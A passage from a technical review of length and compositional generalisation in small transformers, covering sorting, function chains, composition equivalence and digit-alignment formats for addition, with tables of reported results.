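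The proportion of each type of model depends on the starting weights. With numbers up to 128 and starting weights of the same size in both layers, 26 of 100 runs produced a two-stage model. All 100 did when the researchers made the second layer's starting weights 30% larger, and none did when they instead made the first layer's 20% larger. Most of the models trained from these altered weights handled long lists as well or as badly as other models of their type, so the link between type and length generalisation holds even when the researchers choose the type. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of training runs for addition also depends on the seed.

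### How each procedure finds the next number

Suppose a list contains 31, 36, 40 and 58, among other numbers, and the model has just written 31. A single-stage model seems to work like this:

1. The first attention layer gives most of its weight to 36 and some to 40 and other slightly larger numbers.
2. It passes on a weighted mixture of information about these candidates.
3. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and the output layer select one candidate.

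Gatmiry and colleagues infer the last step from cases where the model attended most to the wrong number but still output the right one.

A two-stage model has another chance to find the right number:

1. The first attention layer gives most weight to the correct number, 36, about 86% of the time.
2. The first feed-forward layer turns the result into a rough upper limit for the next number.
3. The second attention layer gives most weight to a number between 31 and that limit, and this is the correct one about 99.5% of the time.
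4. The remaining layers write it.

To test for the upper limit, the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a number they chose while the current number was 250. The second layer's most attended number usually lay between 250 and the chosen number. It rose as the chosen number rose, then levelled off at around 300. This pattern did not hold when the chosen number was very close to 250, so the upper limit probably doesn't explain how two-stage models sort very crowded lists.

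For those lists, the division of work between the layers seems more important, and it depends on the gap, the difference between the current number and the next one. Gatmiry and colleagues redirected attention in 23 two-stage models, trained on 32 numbers from a range of 512, and recorded how often the model then wrote the number they had chosen. At gaps of 20 or more, redirecting the second attention layer worked nearly every time, but changing only the first layer's route to the output that bypasses the second layer almost never worked. At a gap of 1, either intervention could change the answer, with success rates that varied widely between seeds.

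Removing layers gave a similar result. Most two-stage models needed the second attention layer for lists as a whole, but without it they still made no errors on steps with a gap of 1. They therefore seem to sort the most crowded lists mainly with their first layer, as single-stage models do, but more accurately.

Gatmiry and colleagues' count of the tokens that received more than 4% of a layer's attention suggests why. At the training length, there were about 1.5 such tokens in each layer of the two-stage models and 3.6 in the first layer of the single-stage models. At eight times that length, the first layer had 3.1 in the two-stage models and 8.7 in the single-stage models. A first layer that can leave large gaps between numbers to the second layer may be free to specialise in telling close numbers apart.

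### Longer lists have smaller gaps

Longer lists from a fixed range are also more crowded. If a list has *n* different numbers from 1 to *N*, they divide the distance from 0 to *N* + 1 into *n* + 1 gaps with the same average length, which is therefore (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1). The share of gaps that are exactly 1 is *n*/*N*. The table gives both values for *N* = 512, along with the chance that a number and the next three in sorted order are consecutive, such as 70, 71, 72, 73.

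| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps of exactly 1 | Chance of four consecutive numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30.2 | 3% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 64 | 7.9 | 12.5% | 1 in 530 |
| 128 | 4.0 | 25% | 1 in 65 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 50% | 1 in 8 |
| 512 | 1.0 | 100% | Certain |

A list of 512 numbers from this range must include the whole range, so consecutive numbers in the sorted list always differ by 1. In the 16-number training lists, they differed by about 30 on average.

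Gatmiry and colleagues identify this change as a main cause of the single-stage models' failure, and they confirmed the weakness at the training length by testing lists of consecutive numbers. After training on lists of 32 numbers from a range of 256, single-stage models got 89% of the steps right on 32 consecutive numbers, while two-stage models got every step right. Such a list would appear by chance only about once in 10³⁹ training lists.

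The single-stage models' difficulty must come from several close numbers together, rather than from single gaps of 1. A training list of 16 numbers from a range of 256 has on average nearly one pair of neighbours that differ by 1, and the models sorted these lists perfectly. The table shows that going from 16 to 128 numbers makes a gap of 1 eight times as frequent, but a run of four about 600 times as frequent.

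Training on more crowded lists removed the weakness. Single-stage models trained on 64 numbers from a range of 256, with an average gap of about 4, sorted 64 consecutive numbers perfectly. But large gaps became rarer in training as the training lists got longer, so the largest gap that models of both types could handle shrank. A model trained on long lists could therefore do badly on short ones, which have larger gaps.

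The two-stage procedure also depended on its training data. With a range of 256, every two-stage model trained on lists of 16 or more numbers sorted lists of up to 256 numbers almost perfectly, but none trained on shorter lists did. Among models trained on lists of only four numbers, those whose first layer attended more to the input list at a gap of 1 tended to do better on long lists.

The test on consecutive numbers proves that crowding alone can cause errors, but not that it accounts for the whole decline with length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, in models with a fixed vocabulary, attention also has to spread out when there are enough tokens. Earlier sorting experiments found signs of both problems. In *Neural Execution Engines* (2020), Yan, Swersky and colleagues trained transformers on lists of up to eight numbers from 0 to 255, and accuracy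 fell below 10% on lists of 100. The models often confused close numbers, and their attention became less sharp after about eight outputs.

Yan and colleagues then changed how the model represented numbers, along with other details. The new version sorted short lists well, even though 40% of the test data consisted of numbers close in value, but it still failed on longer lists. A model that learned to mask the numbers it had already sorted reached 100% accuracy on lists of 100. So difficulty with close numbers probably wasn't the only reason for the failure on long lists, although long lists can also contain more close numbers at once than short lists.

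### Finding the minimum and giving change

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same two-layer architecture to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Some models again needed the second attention layer and others didn't, but this time the models that didn't need it did better on longer lists.

Two-stage models made mistakes when many numbers were close to the minimum. Single-stage models did better on these lists but worse on some lists with duplicates. The researchers suggest that duplicates are hard because the attention weights on copies of a competing number add up. If the second-smallest number appears ten times, the minimum needs more than ten times the attention weight of each copy to outweigh them combined.

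Both kinds of difficult list become more common with length, but not equally. In a list of 512 numbers, the average gap is about 8, compared with about 240 in training, so the minimum has many more close competitors. Yet the second-smallest number still has only about a 6% chance of appearing more than once. If repeated competitors cause single-stage models to fail, longer random lists will seldom trigger that failure, though they will often trigger the failure of two-stage models.

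In the third task, the model had to give change by always using the largest coin that fits. With coins worth 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 29, the remainders are 17, 5 and 0. Gatmiry and colleagues trained on sets of eight coin values and tested on larger sets. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second attention layer tended to generalise better, but the link was weaker and the models did not fall into two clear groups.

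A length curve can therefore distinguish models that have the same accuracy at the training length, but it can't identify the procedure behind the difference. The models that do better on longer inputs need both layers for sorting but only one for minimum-finding. Even in sorting, models don't always need both layers to handle long lists. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads, single-stage models also sorted long lists, as did models with only one layer and two heads.

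Researchers can find a weakness such as crowding by testing chosen inputs, without access to the model's internals. They have to remove parts of the model to learn which layers it needs, and intervene on what passes between those parts to learn what they contribute. Removal alone would have suggested that two-stage models always depend on their second layer, but most can do without it at a gap of 1.

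### Holding content fixed while length changes

Researchers could separate the effect of length from that of crowding by comparing short and long lists with the same average gap between numbers. Suppose a model trains on lists of 16 numbers drawn from 1 to 512. If the 16 numbers are instead drawn from a random stretch of 67 consecutive integers, the average gap is about 4, the same as for 128 numbers drawn from the full range. If the model sorts these short lists well but fails on the long ones, the average gap cannot explain the failure.

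Keeping the average gap between numbers the same as in training is harder for longer lists, because 128 numbers with an average gap of 30 need a range of about 3,900. Training could cover this range by drawing each list of 16 from a different stretch of 512 consecutive numbers, so that the model still trains on every number token. Test lists of 128 could then use the whole range, but they would combine numbers too far apart to have appeared together in a training list, so the test would still change more than length.

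Matching the average gap may not be enough. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer transformers with two heads on lists of ten numbers from 0 to 50, which have an average gap of 4.7. They lowered the average to 2.2 by removing widely spaced lists, without changing the list length. A model trained on these crowded lists did considerably worse on ordinary lists than on crowded ones. In some cases the two heads divided the numbers between them, and in others one head copied numbers while the other adjusted its output. The arrangement depended on the spread of the gaps as well as their average. Urdshals and Urdshals also built lists by adding up gaps from a fixed set, which lets researchers control the whole distribution of gaps.

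Another approach is to vary length and content separately, as van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) did in *MLRegTest* for 1,800 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with a finite number of states can recognise). They trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on strings of 20 to 29 symbols to decide whether a string belongs to a language. Some test strings were random, and others came in pairs that differed by a single edit, with only one string of each pair in the language. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores 50.

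| Test strings | 20–29 symbols | 31–50 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.4 | 88.8 |
| Pairs that differ by one edit | 78.1 | 73.4 |

Closely matched pairs lowered accuracy by about 16 points at either length, whereas longer strings lowered it by only about 5. The GRU, one of the recurrent networks, scored 84.5% on short closely matched pairs and 84.6% on long ones, so many of its mistakes were not due to greater length. A length test using only random strings, on which it scored 96.6%, would have missed most of these mistakes.

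Researchers can sometimes filter an existing test set. In the arithmetic experiments from the first section, Yang and colleagues reported 76.4% accuracy on the longest traces for the model that works on each function call in a fresh context. When they kept only traces with no context longer than those in training, accuracy rose to 85.0%.

To test large language models on longer inputs, researchers often keep the question and relevant facts fixed and add filler. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) required that the filler neither contradict the facts nor interfere with reasoning about them. The average accuracy of five models still fell from 0.92 to 0.68 by the time inputs reached 3,000 tokens. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only copies of the relevant paragraphs, so irrelevant text was not the only cause.

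Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, went further and masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but kept the original position indices. Performance still dropped, and they concluded that length alone hurts performance. But masking leaves a long stretch of positions with no visible tokens, which is itself unfamiliar to a model. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this by asking small language models to retrieve a code, such as the secret code of the river, from a long text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 96–99% when the filler was visible but 48–54% when it was masked.

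Statements in the same format as the relevant one lowered accuracy much more, to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. Liu chose the subject of each same-format statement at random from 51 nouns, so longer texts contained more of these conflicts, on average 0.8 at 512 tokens and 50.5 at 32,768. As with the crowded number lists, using a fixed random generator changed the content of the input as well as its length.

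However, visible filler can be harmful. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, about 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Researchers who pad inputs to test length therefore need to compare several kinds of filler.

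## Chains of functions: operations in new places and in longer chains

Filler mostly lowered accuracy in the experiments above, but it can raise accuracy in tests built from chains of named operations. With filler, a chain that never occurred in training can compute a function the model has already learned. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, along with a second effect that depends on where each operation occurs in the chain.

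Their inputs name up to six operations and then give a string of six different letters. The model has to apply the operations in order. The operations are:

- `shift`, which replaces every letter with the next one in the alphabet, and z with a;
- `sort`, which puts the letters in alphabetical order;
- `filter`, which keeps only the vowels;
- `mode`, which returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first if several tie;
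- `concatenate`, which appends a second string from the input;
- `union`, which also joins the two strings but drops repeated letters.

No chain uses an operation twice, so there are 30 chains of two operations and 720 chains of six. In the basic test, Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on 80% of the chains of one length and tested them on the other 20%. They scored answers by exact match and used five seeds. Answer-only models wrote the final string immediately, while step-by-step models wrote the result of every operation in turn. All the models learned their training chains and got 90–100% right when they applied those chains to new strings.

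### Different chains that compute the same function

Pruthi and colleagues call two chains composition equivalent if they give the same output for every string in some set. One of their examples compares the chain `filter`, `mode`, `sort` with the chain `mode`, `sort`, `filter`, where `filter` keeps only vowels. On "banana", the first chain keeps the three a's and reduces them to a single a, which leaves nothing to sort. The second selects a as the most frequent letter in the whole word, then keeps it because it is a vowel. The two chains agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. They differ on "season", where the first returns a, while the second selects s and then filters it out.

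Other pairs of functions give the same result in either order for all or most strings. Sorting never changes which letter is most frequent, so the order of `sort` and `mode` doesn't matter. `sort` and `shift` can also be swapped unless the string contains a z, and about 77% of strings with six different letters contain none. A model that has learned one order as a single function can then answer correctly for the other without carrying out its steps.

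To remove this overlap, Pruthi and colleagues replaced the string operations with six random one-to-one tables. Each table turned every letter into a different letter, and no two chains of the tables computed the same function. They also ran both tests with every chain padded to seven places using a "do nothing" operation.

| Operations | Padding | Answer-only models | Step-by-step models |
|---|---|---|---|
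| Random tables | No | 0% for every chain length from two to six | Near-perfect |
| Random tables | Yes | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| String operations | No | Partly successful, best on chains of four to six | Near-perfect |
| String operations | Yes | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |

The 0% score on unpadded tables is more informative than most of the failures in earlier sections because the test chains are no longer than the training chains, contain no new symbols and use tables that occurred in every place during training. A larger, twelve-layer model showed the same pattern.

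The training data also usually determine the outputs of held-out chains, at least for chains of two tables. Suppose training lacks "A then B" but includes "A then D", "C then D" and "C then B". To find what "A then B" does to a letter, we can look up what "A then D" turns it into, then find the letter that "C then D" turns into the same thing. Because the tables are one-to-one, C must turn this second letter into whatever A turns the first one into, so applying "C then B" to the second letter gives the answer. In the COGS subject test, by contrast, the training data did not determine whether subjects could contain the held-out phrases.

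The models had evidently learned whole chains instead of reusable tables. Step-by-step models had an easier task because their training examples showed each table's effect separately.

### How padding creates overlap

A "do nothing" operation can go anywhere in a chain without changing the result. With six tables and one such operation, there are 5,040 padded chains but only 720 functions, each with seven versions. If a random split puts 80% of the padded chains in training, then on average 4.8 of the six other versions of a test chain are in the training set. The chance that none are is about 1 in 16,000, so almost every "unseen" chain computes a function that appeared in training.

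In a separate experiment, Pruthi and colleagues found that answer-only models needed at least four or five versions of a function in training to recognise the others. A random split provides at least four versions for about 90% of test chains, which is consistent with the high scores.

These models learned to ignore the padding, and this carries over to new inputs. But the same models without padding scored 0% on new chains of tables, so the high score does not show that they could apply known tables in a new order.

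### Varying the amount of overlap

For the string operations, Pruthi and colleagues controlled the overlap directly. They linked any two chains that gave the same output for at least 1% of 1,000 random strings, and put chains connected by such links into one class. The 720 chains of six operations formed 14 classes. They then varied how many test chains belonged to a class that also occurred in training, while keeping the test set the same size.

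| Test chains with a class also in training | Accuracy of answer-only models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

A fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters also improved as overlap increased. Accuracy stayed below 100% even with full overlap, which Pruthi and colleagues attribute to chains that agree on only some strings and to classes with very few members.

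The low threshold of 1% matters because when the researchers linked only chains that agreed on at least 95% of strings, accuracy was 84%, even though no class appeared on both sides of the split. Many chains that agreed on fewer strings then fell into different classes, and the overlap between them was enough for the models to do well. A benchmark designer who removed only exact duplicates could therefore still overestimate how well models generalise.

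However, splitting by class may remove a typical ending as well as familiar functions. Most chains in one class ended with `union` or `concatenate` followed by `shift`, while another class usually ended with `union` and `concatenate`. The random tables give cleaner evidence, because a random split of their chains held out functions without holding out any table from a particular place.

### Right answers with wrong steps

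Researchers can spot shortcuts in step-by-step models by comparing the written steps with the answer. On the string operations, Pruthi and colleagues found that these models sometimes wrote incorrect intermediate strings and still got the final string right. On unpadded random tables, where no two chains are equivalent, their scores for the final string and the full sequence of steps were identical.

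*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* has a more extreme case with only two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Their order doesn't affect the result, so APPL becomes CCYN either way. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got every answer right but every written sequence of steps wrong, because they wrote the steps in the order used in training.

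In the same study, models trained on three of the four possible chains of two operations got almost no final answers right on the fourth, so writing out steps is not enough when training contains so few chains. Pruthi and colleagues trained their step-by-step models on at least 24 different chains, in which each operation came before and after several others.

### Rereading an earlier success

Pruthi and colleagues took the random tables from *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023). That study used strings of six symbols from a set of ten, and chains with five places. Each place could hold one of its own four tables or a "do nothing" option, which allowed 5⁵ = 3,125 chains. Transformers that worked step by step and were trained on only 100 of these chains could carry out nearly all the rest.

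Answer-only models did much worse but did not score zero. Pruthi and colleagues suggest two reasons: the averages included chains from training, and padding may have created equivalent chains. We can check the first with arithmetic. Ramesh and colleagues scored each symbol separately, so guessing gives 10%. A model that had memorised 1,000 of the 3,125 chains and guessed on the others would average (1,000 + 0.1 × 2,125)/3,125, or 39%. The table compares such predictions with the measured averages from an earlier manuscript of *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*.

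| Chains | Number in training | Memorising and guessing | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tables (3,125 chains) | 100 | 13% | 9% |
| | 500 | 24% | 21% |
| | 1,000 | 39% | 38% |
| | 2,000 | 68% | 66% |
| Two tables (625 chains) | 100 | 24% | 21% |
| | 250 | 46% | 44% |
| | 500 | 82% | 88% |

Memorising explains every row except the last. Equivalence through padding seems unnecessary as an explanation and probably did not occur, because each place had its own tables and moving a table to another place was not allowed. In the last row, even if the model was perfect on its 500 training chains, it must have got about 40% of the symbols right on the other 125. That is well above guessing, although it would get hardly any complete strings right at that rate.

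Another experiment by Ramesh and colleagues suggests that answer-only models can succeed without relying on equivalence. They combined 25 tables with 25 rearrangements of the string's six places, which gives 625 different functions. After training on 250 of these combinations, an answer-only transformer averaged 99% over all 625, whereas memorising the 250 and guessing on the rest would give 46%. The model must have combined known operations to compute new functions.

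Ramesh and colleagues suspect this worked because a table changes which symbols appear and a rearrangement changes only where they appear, so a model can handle the two separately. With two tables, the second is applied to the result of the first, so an answer-only model has to apply the first table in an earlier layer. If it has learned table F in an early layer and table G in a later one, it can apply F and then G but not G and then F. It needs copies of the tables in several layers to handle both orders. Pruthi and colleagues' claim that answer-only models need shared functions therefore fits the operations they tested but does not hold for every kind of operation.

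### Operations in places where they were rare

The second factor is coverage, which Pruthi and colleagues measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each place *j* in the chain, let *P*ⱼ(*t*) be the share of test chains with operation *t* in that place, and *Q*ⱼ(*t*) the share of training chains. For chains with *k* places, the coverage shift by position is

*D*_pos = (1/*k*) Σⱼ Σₜ *P*ⱼ(*t*) ln(*P*ⱼ(*t*)/*Q*ⱼ(*t*)).

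The measure is 0 if every operation is as common in every place at test as in training. It grows when the test often puts operations in places where they were rare in training.

For a small example, take chains of two places filled with `sort` or `shift`, and allow repeats. Half the test chains are `sort shift` and half are `shift sort`. If training consists of equal numbers of `sort sort` and `shift shift`, each operation fills each place half the time in both sets, and *D*_pos is 0. If 90% of the training chains are `sort sort` and 10% are `shift shift`, each place contributes

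0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51,

and the average over the two places is also 0.51. With only 1% `shift shift`, it would be 1.61. If `shift` never occurred in training, the divergence would be infinite.

In the first training set in this example, `sort` also never comes directly before `shift`, a gap that *D*_pos cannot detect. Pruthi and colleagues therefore apply the same formula to neighbouring pairs of operations. This coverage shift by pair is infinite in the example, although the shift by position is 0.

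The researchers made some operations more likely than others in each place during training and reversed the preference at test. At the strongest setting, half the operations had 220 times the sampling weight of the other half in a given place. Accuracy fell steadily as *D*_pos grew, for both answer-only and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models with absolute position encoding lost more than those with relative encoding, especially on the random tables. Untrained position indices cannot explain this loss, because all prompts had the same fixed format and the models had seen every position in training, though rarely with some of the operations.

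Stronger preferences also reduced the number of different chains, from 360 to 50 at the strongest setting when sampling could repeat chains. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained control models on equally few chains, chosen without a preference for places. For the string operations, the lack of variety explained part of the loss, but coverage by position still had a clear effect. For the random tables, coverage accounted for almost all of the loss. Coverage by pair mattered less there, and accuracy held up until some pairs were missing from training altogether.

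Ramesh and colleagues tested the extreme case, moving tables to places where they had never occurred in training. After training on 100 chains with every table in its usual place, their step-by-step model scored 100% on new chains of the same kind. When one or more tables moved to a new place, it scored 10–13%, about the level of guessing. It failed because it had learned to apply each table only in its usual place. Adding chains with displaced tables to the training data partly helped. When the model was trained on 100 of these chains, the single tables and ten ordinary chains, its accuracy on full chains of five tables was 68% with one table displaced and 48% with all five displaced.

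### Chains with more or fewer operations

Pruthi and colleagues also trained models on chains with one number of operations and tested them on chains with a different number. They padded all chains to seven places, so this is not a length split as defined here. They note that they do not test length generalisation, since the prompts never get longer.

Padding again changes how often the "do nothing" operation appears. With six operations in seven places, one place in seven contains it. With three operations, four places in seven do. If padding falls in random places, going from six operations in training to five at test gives a *D*_pos of 0.07, going to three gives 0.50, and going to one gives 1.28. Going from three in training to six at test gives 0.40. Chains with six operations also never contain two "do nothing" operations in a row, whereas shorter chains often do.

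Step-by-step models did well only when the number of operations was close to the number in training, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to these shifts in coverage. Answer-only models failed on any number of random tables other than the training number. They had some success on string operations near the training number, where adding or removing an operation often leaves the result unchanged. In one setting, their accuracy fell towards zero both on chains of five and six operations and on single operations, so a researcher who tested only the longer chains might have blamed length.

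Coverage and equivalence can also interact. With padded random tables, answer-only models with absolute encoding stopped improving once about half the test functions had another version in training. Most of their remaining errors were on chains that began with "do nothing" padding, where the models had learned the function but did not apply it.

### Programs that solve the same problem

To test whether equivalence matters outside artificial tasks, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to predict the output of programs. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that includes several solutions to each problem. Solutions to the same problem compute the same function, so they are equivalent in the same sense as the chains.

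The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each. They added four of the solutions to the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine of the problems, keeping the total number of examples constant. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially as they included more problems, but barely changed for problems they had left out. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference, so the model was not simply using the names to recognise the problems.

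This agrees with the results on chains but is weaker evidence, because two solutions to one problem often share lines of code as well as computing the same function, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Pruthi and colleagues say they could not control the length, order or coverage of operations in real programs, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement. They also leave open how far their results apply to operations arranged in trees or graphs, as in COGS and PCFG SET, rather than in a single chain.

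### New chains and new functions

The command pattern missing from SCAN made its length split harder than a test of length alone, but composition equivalence can make a split easier than it looks. In PCFG SET, applying `swap` twice restores the original string, so a nine-operation input that contains `swap swap` computes the same function as a seven-operation input. The split still counts it as longer than anything in training. A model could also pass a position split by treating an operation in a new place as part of a familiar function, as the models did with `sort` and `mode`.

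Pruthi and colleagues therefore propose counting a chain as unseen only if no training chain computes the same function. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) makes the related point that a learner relying on pattern matching can generalise reliably only to inputs that can be made from its training examples by swapping parts that always have the same effect.

Theoretical results can support stronger conclusions from a model's success. Ahuja and Mansouri's *On provable length and compositional generalization* proves for several architectures that a model can generalise to longer inputs or new combinations only if its representation of the inputs closely matches the true structure. The result applies to generalisation across a defined range of inputs, which a high score on a finite test does not establish.

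For short chains of known operations, researchers can check whether any test chain computes the same function as a training chain by running all the chains on the same random strings and comparing the outputs. They can then separately score the test chains that compute new functions. If a model also succeeds on those, and training never showed it the operations in the same places and pairs, memorised functions and familiar positions are not enough to explain its success.

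## Addition and parity: input format, random seeds and what theory predicts

Adding two numbers by hand also means repeating a known operation once per column, so a longer sum only needs more repetitions. Yet Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit sums, could not add 20-digit numbers. Much of the difficulty comes from the way people write sums.

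### Matching the digits

A child who adds 653 and 49 on paper writes units under units and tens under tens. A transformer gets the digits in a row, often with a zero in front of the shorter number:

`6 5 3 + 0 4 9 =`

To add 653 and 049, a model has to add 3 and 9, then 5, 4 and the carried 1, then 6, 0 and another carried 1. The two digits in each pair are four places apart in the input, but would be 41 places apart if the numbers had 40 digits each, and 101 if they had 100. A model that pairs digits by distance therefore needs, for longer numbers, distances that it never used in training.

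Writing the answer in the usual order causes a separate problem, because even the first digit can depend on the carries in every other column. For example, 653 + 46 is 699, but 653 + 47 is 700. Researchers therefore often have the model write the answer in reverse, starting with the units. Each digit then depends on two input digits and a carry, which the model can work out from the digit it has just written. In 653 + 49, the tens digits add up to 9 but the answer has a 0 there, so a 1 must have been carried from the units, and a 1 must also be carried to the hundreds.

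Reversing all the numbers doesn't mark which digits the model should pair. The two digits it needs next are seven and three places behind the latest token in a three-digit sum, but 201 and 100 places behind in a hundred-digit sum.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* introduced index markers to solve this. Each digit has a marker in front of it, and digits of equal place value have the same marker:

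`a3 b5 c6 + a9 b4 c0 = a2 b0 c7`

After writing `b` in the answer, the model can find the two earlier `b`s and read the digits that follow them, however far back they are. The markers for each example are a random run from a longer ordered list, so short sums also train the markers that long sums need. But the markers double the length of the sequences, and the model has to write them too.

### From 40 digits to 100, in some runs

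In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) combined reversed numbers and index markers with randomised positions and FIRE, a relative position encoding that learns how attention should depend on distance. They trained transformers with 25 million parameters on sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right.

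Without the markers, none of the four encodings generalised to longer sums, and some models did badly even on new 40-digit sums. When models trained on ten-digit sums failed on eleven digits, they often used digits next to the ones they should have added, which is consistent with difficulty matching up the digits. Carrying doesn't seem to have been a major obstacle, since errors were about as common without a carry as with one.

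All ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Every run fitted the training data almost perfectly and made no mistakes on new sums of the trained lengths, but accuracy on longer sums varied widely. As with the two sorting procedures, perfect accuracy at the trained lengths did not show which runs would succeed on longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues then combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the data. Changing only the ordering could greatly change accuracy on longer sums, although some starting weights did well with every ordering.

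Larger models were not more reliable. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums, more than one with 268 million.

The best of ten runs is a poor guide to a typical run. If each run had only a one-in-five chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 89% of the time. The 98% result shows that ordinary training can produce a transformer that adds 100-digit numbers in this format, but not that it usually does.

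### Shared position numbers

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, put the matching into the position encoding instead of the text. They gave digits of equal place value the same position number. For 653 + 49 = 702, with a reversed answer and extra zeros, the numbering could be:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
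| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

In sums of any length, the model always needs the input digits whose position number is one lower than the latest token's. After the `=` at 9 it needs the digits at 8, and after the `2` at 8 it needs those at 7. In training, the numbering starts from a random value so that short sums train every position vector that long sums use.

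With 30-digit training, one-layer transformers had a median accuracy over eight runs of more than 95% on sums of up to 200 digits. The table compares the longest sums the two methods could handle. Cho and colleagues counted a length as handled if median accuracy exceeded 95%, but Zhou and colleagues do not give an exact threshold. Cho and colleagues did not test beyond 200 digits in this experiment.

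| Longest training sums | Index markers and FIRE | Shared position numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 |

As a control, Cho and colleagues trained models with positions numbered consecutively from a random start. This trains all the position vectors but gives matching digits different numbers. These models did not generalise well to longer sums, so training every position vector was not enough.

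For each run, the researchers kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on 200-digit validation sums, so the reported lengths are somewhat more favourable than if they had used only short sums to choose it.

### What the format contributes

Shared position numbers mark which digits belong together. They also help the model stop, because the last digit of the answer has a position number that no input digit has. The model still has to learn what any two digits and a carry add up to, when to carry, and how to keep doing this correctly when there are many more tokens.

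Cho and colleagues found signs of this division of work in a small trained model. One head attended mainly to the two digits to be added, and the other to the previous column, including the digit already written there, which is needed to work out the carry. They also proved that a one-layer transformer with two heads can add very long numbers in this format. By their formula, vectors with 64 entries are enough for more than eight million digits.

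A pass with these aids is therefore good evidence that the model learned to add columns and pass on carries up to the tested length. It isn't evidence that the model can find the columns in an ordinary written sum, because the aids identify them. A model that fails without the aids may still be able to carry, since its mistakes may all come from pairing the wrong digits.

The format doesn't guarantee success either, since Zhou and colleagues' results varied between runs. Cho and colleagues' six-layer models also did slightly worse than their shallower ones, although a deeper model can represent the same solution. Cho and colleagues suspect that the deeper models learned shortcuts that worked only at the trained lengths. Their method also requires someone to know already which parts of the input correspond, and they leave open how to apply it to ordinary language, where nobody can simply number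 the matching parts.

### One fault behind another

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, studied the failures that remain once layout is no longer a problem. The models were tiny, with one or two layers and vectors of 16 or 32 numbers. They trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the form `49+07=056`. These sums cover all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so three-digit sums require no new column additions.

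A model with learned absolute positions got 92% of the two-digit sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with extra zeros, as in `049+007=0056`, the model got only 0.08% right. Adding sums in this format to the training data raised that score to 44%. A simplified version of shared position numbers did not improve exact match, perhaps because these models trained on only one length, whereas Cho and colleagues' models trained on many.

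The models still failed on real three-digit sums after the layout was repaired. In training, the hundreds digit of the answer was always 0 or 1, because it could only be a carry from the tens. The models kept treating it as a carry and ranked 0 or 1 above the correct digit. Training on examples aimed at this mistake reversed the ranking, but adding the same amount of ordinary data did not.

Even then, the models got at most 4.5% of three-digit sums completely right. They often had the first two digits of the answer right and the last two wrong. Further training that taught the last two digits together with the correct leading ones worked best, and brought two-layer models to 72–75%. When these models still got a sum wrong but had the leading digits right, the tens digit was nearly always the only wrong digit.

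These models were so small that some of the faults may come from a lack of capacity. After the layout repair, the one-layer model got only 59% of the two-digit sums right. The order of the faults also depends partly on the order in which Shintani repaired them. But the result for the hundreds digit is useful beyond these models, because it reveals a position split hidden inside a length split. The training data contained all ten digits, but only two of them appeared in the hundreds place of an answer.

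### A short program for every length

Index markers make addition into a task that a transformer can do with the same few operations at any length. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* turns this idea into a general conjecture, using RASP-L, a restricted version of the RASP language that Bruns used for the COGS tests. A RASP-L program has no loops, and each of its lines needs at most one transformer layer. According to the conjecture, a fully trained transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

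- a single transformer could give the right next token at every length;
- a short RASP-L program describes how;
- the training data rule out any shorter program that fits them but gives wrong answers elsewhere.

Counting meets these conditions. The input is a start marker, two numbers and the symbol `>`, and the model must count from the first number to the second. For `2 5 >`, it writes `2 3 4 5` and stops. To choose each token, it can follow this program:

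1. Find the latest start marker and read the two numbers after it, *a* and *b*.
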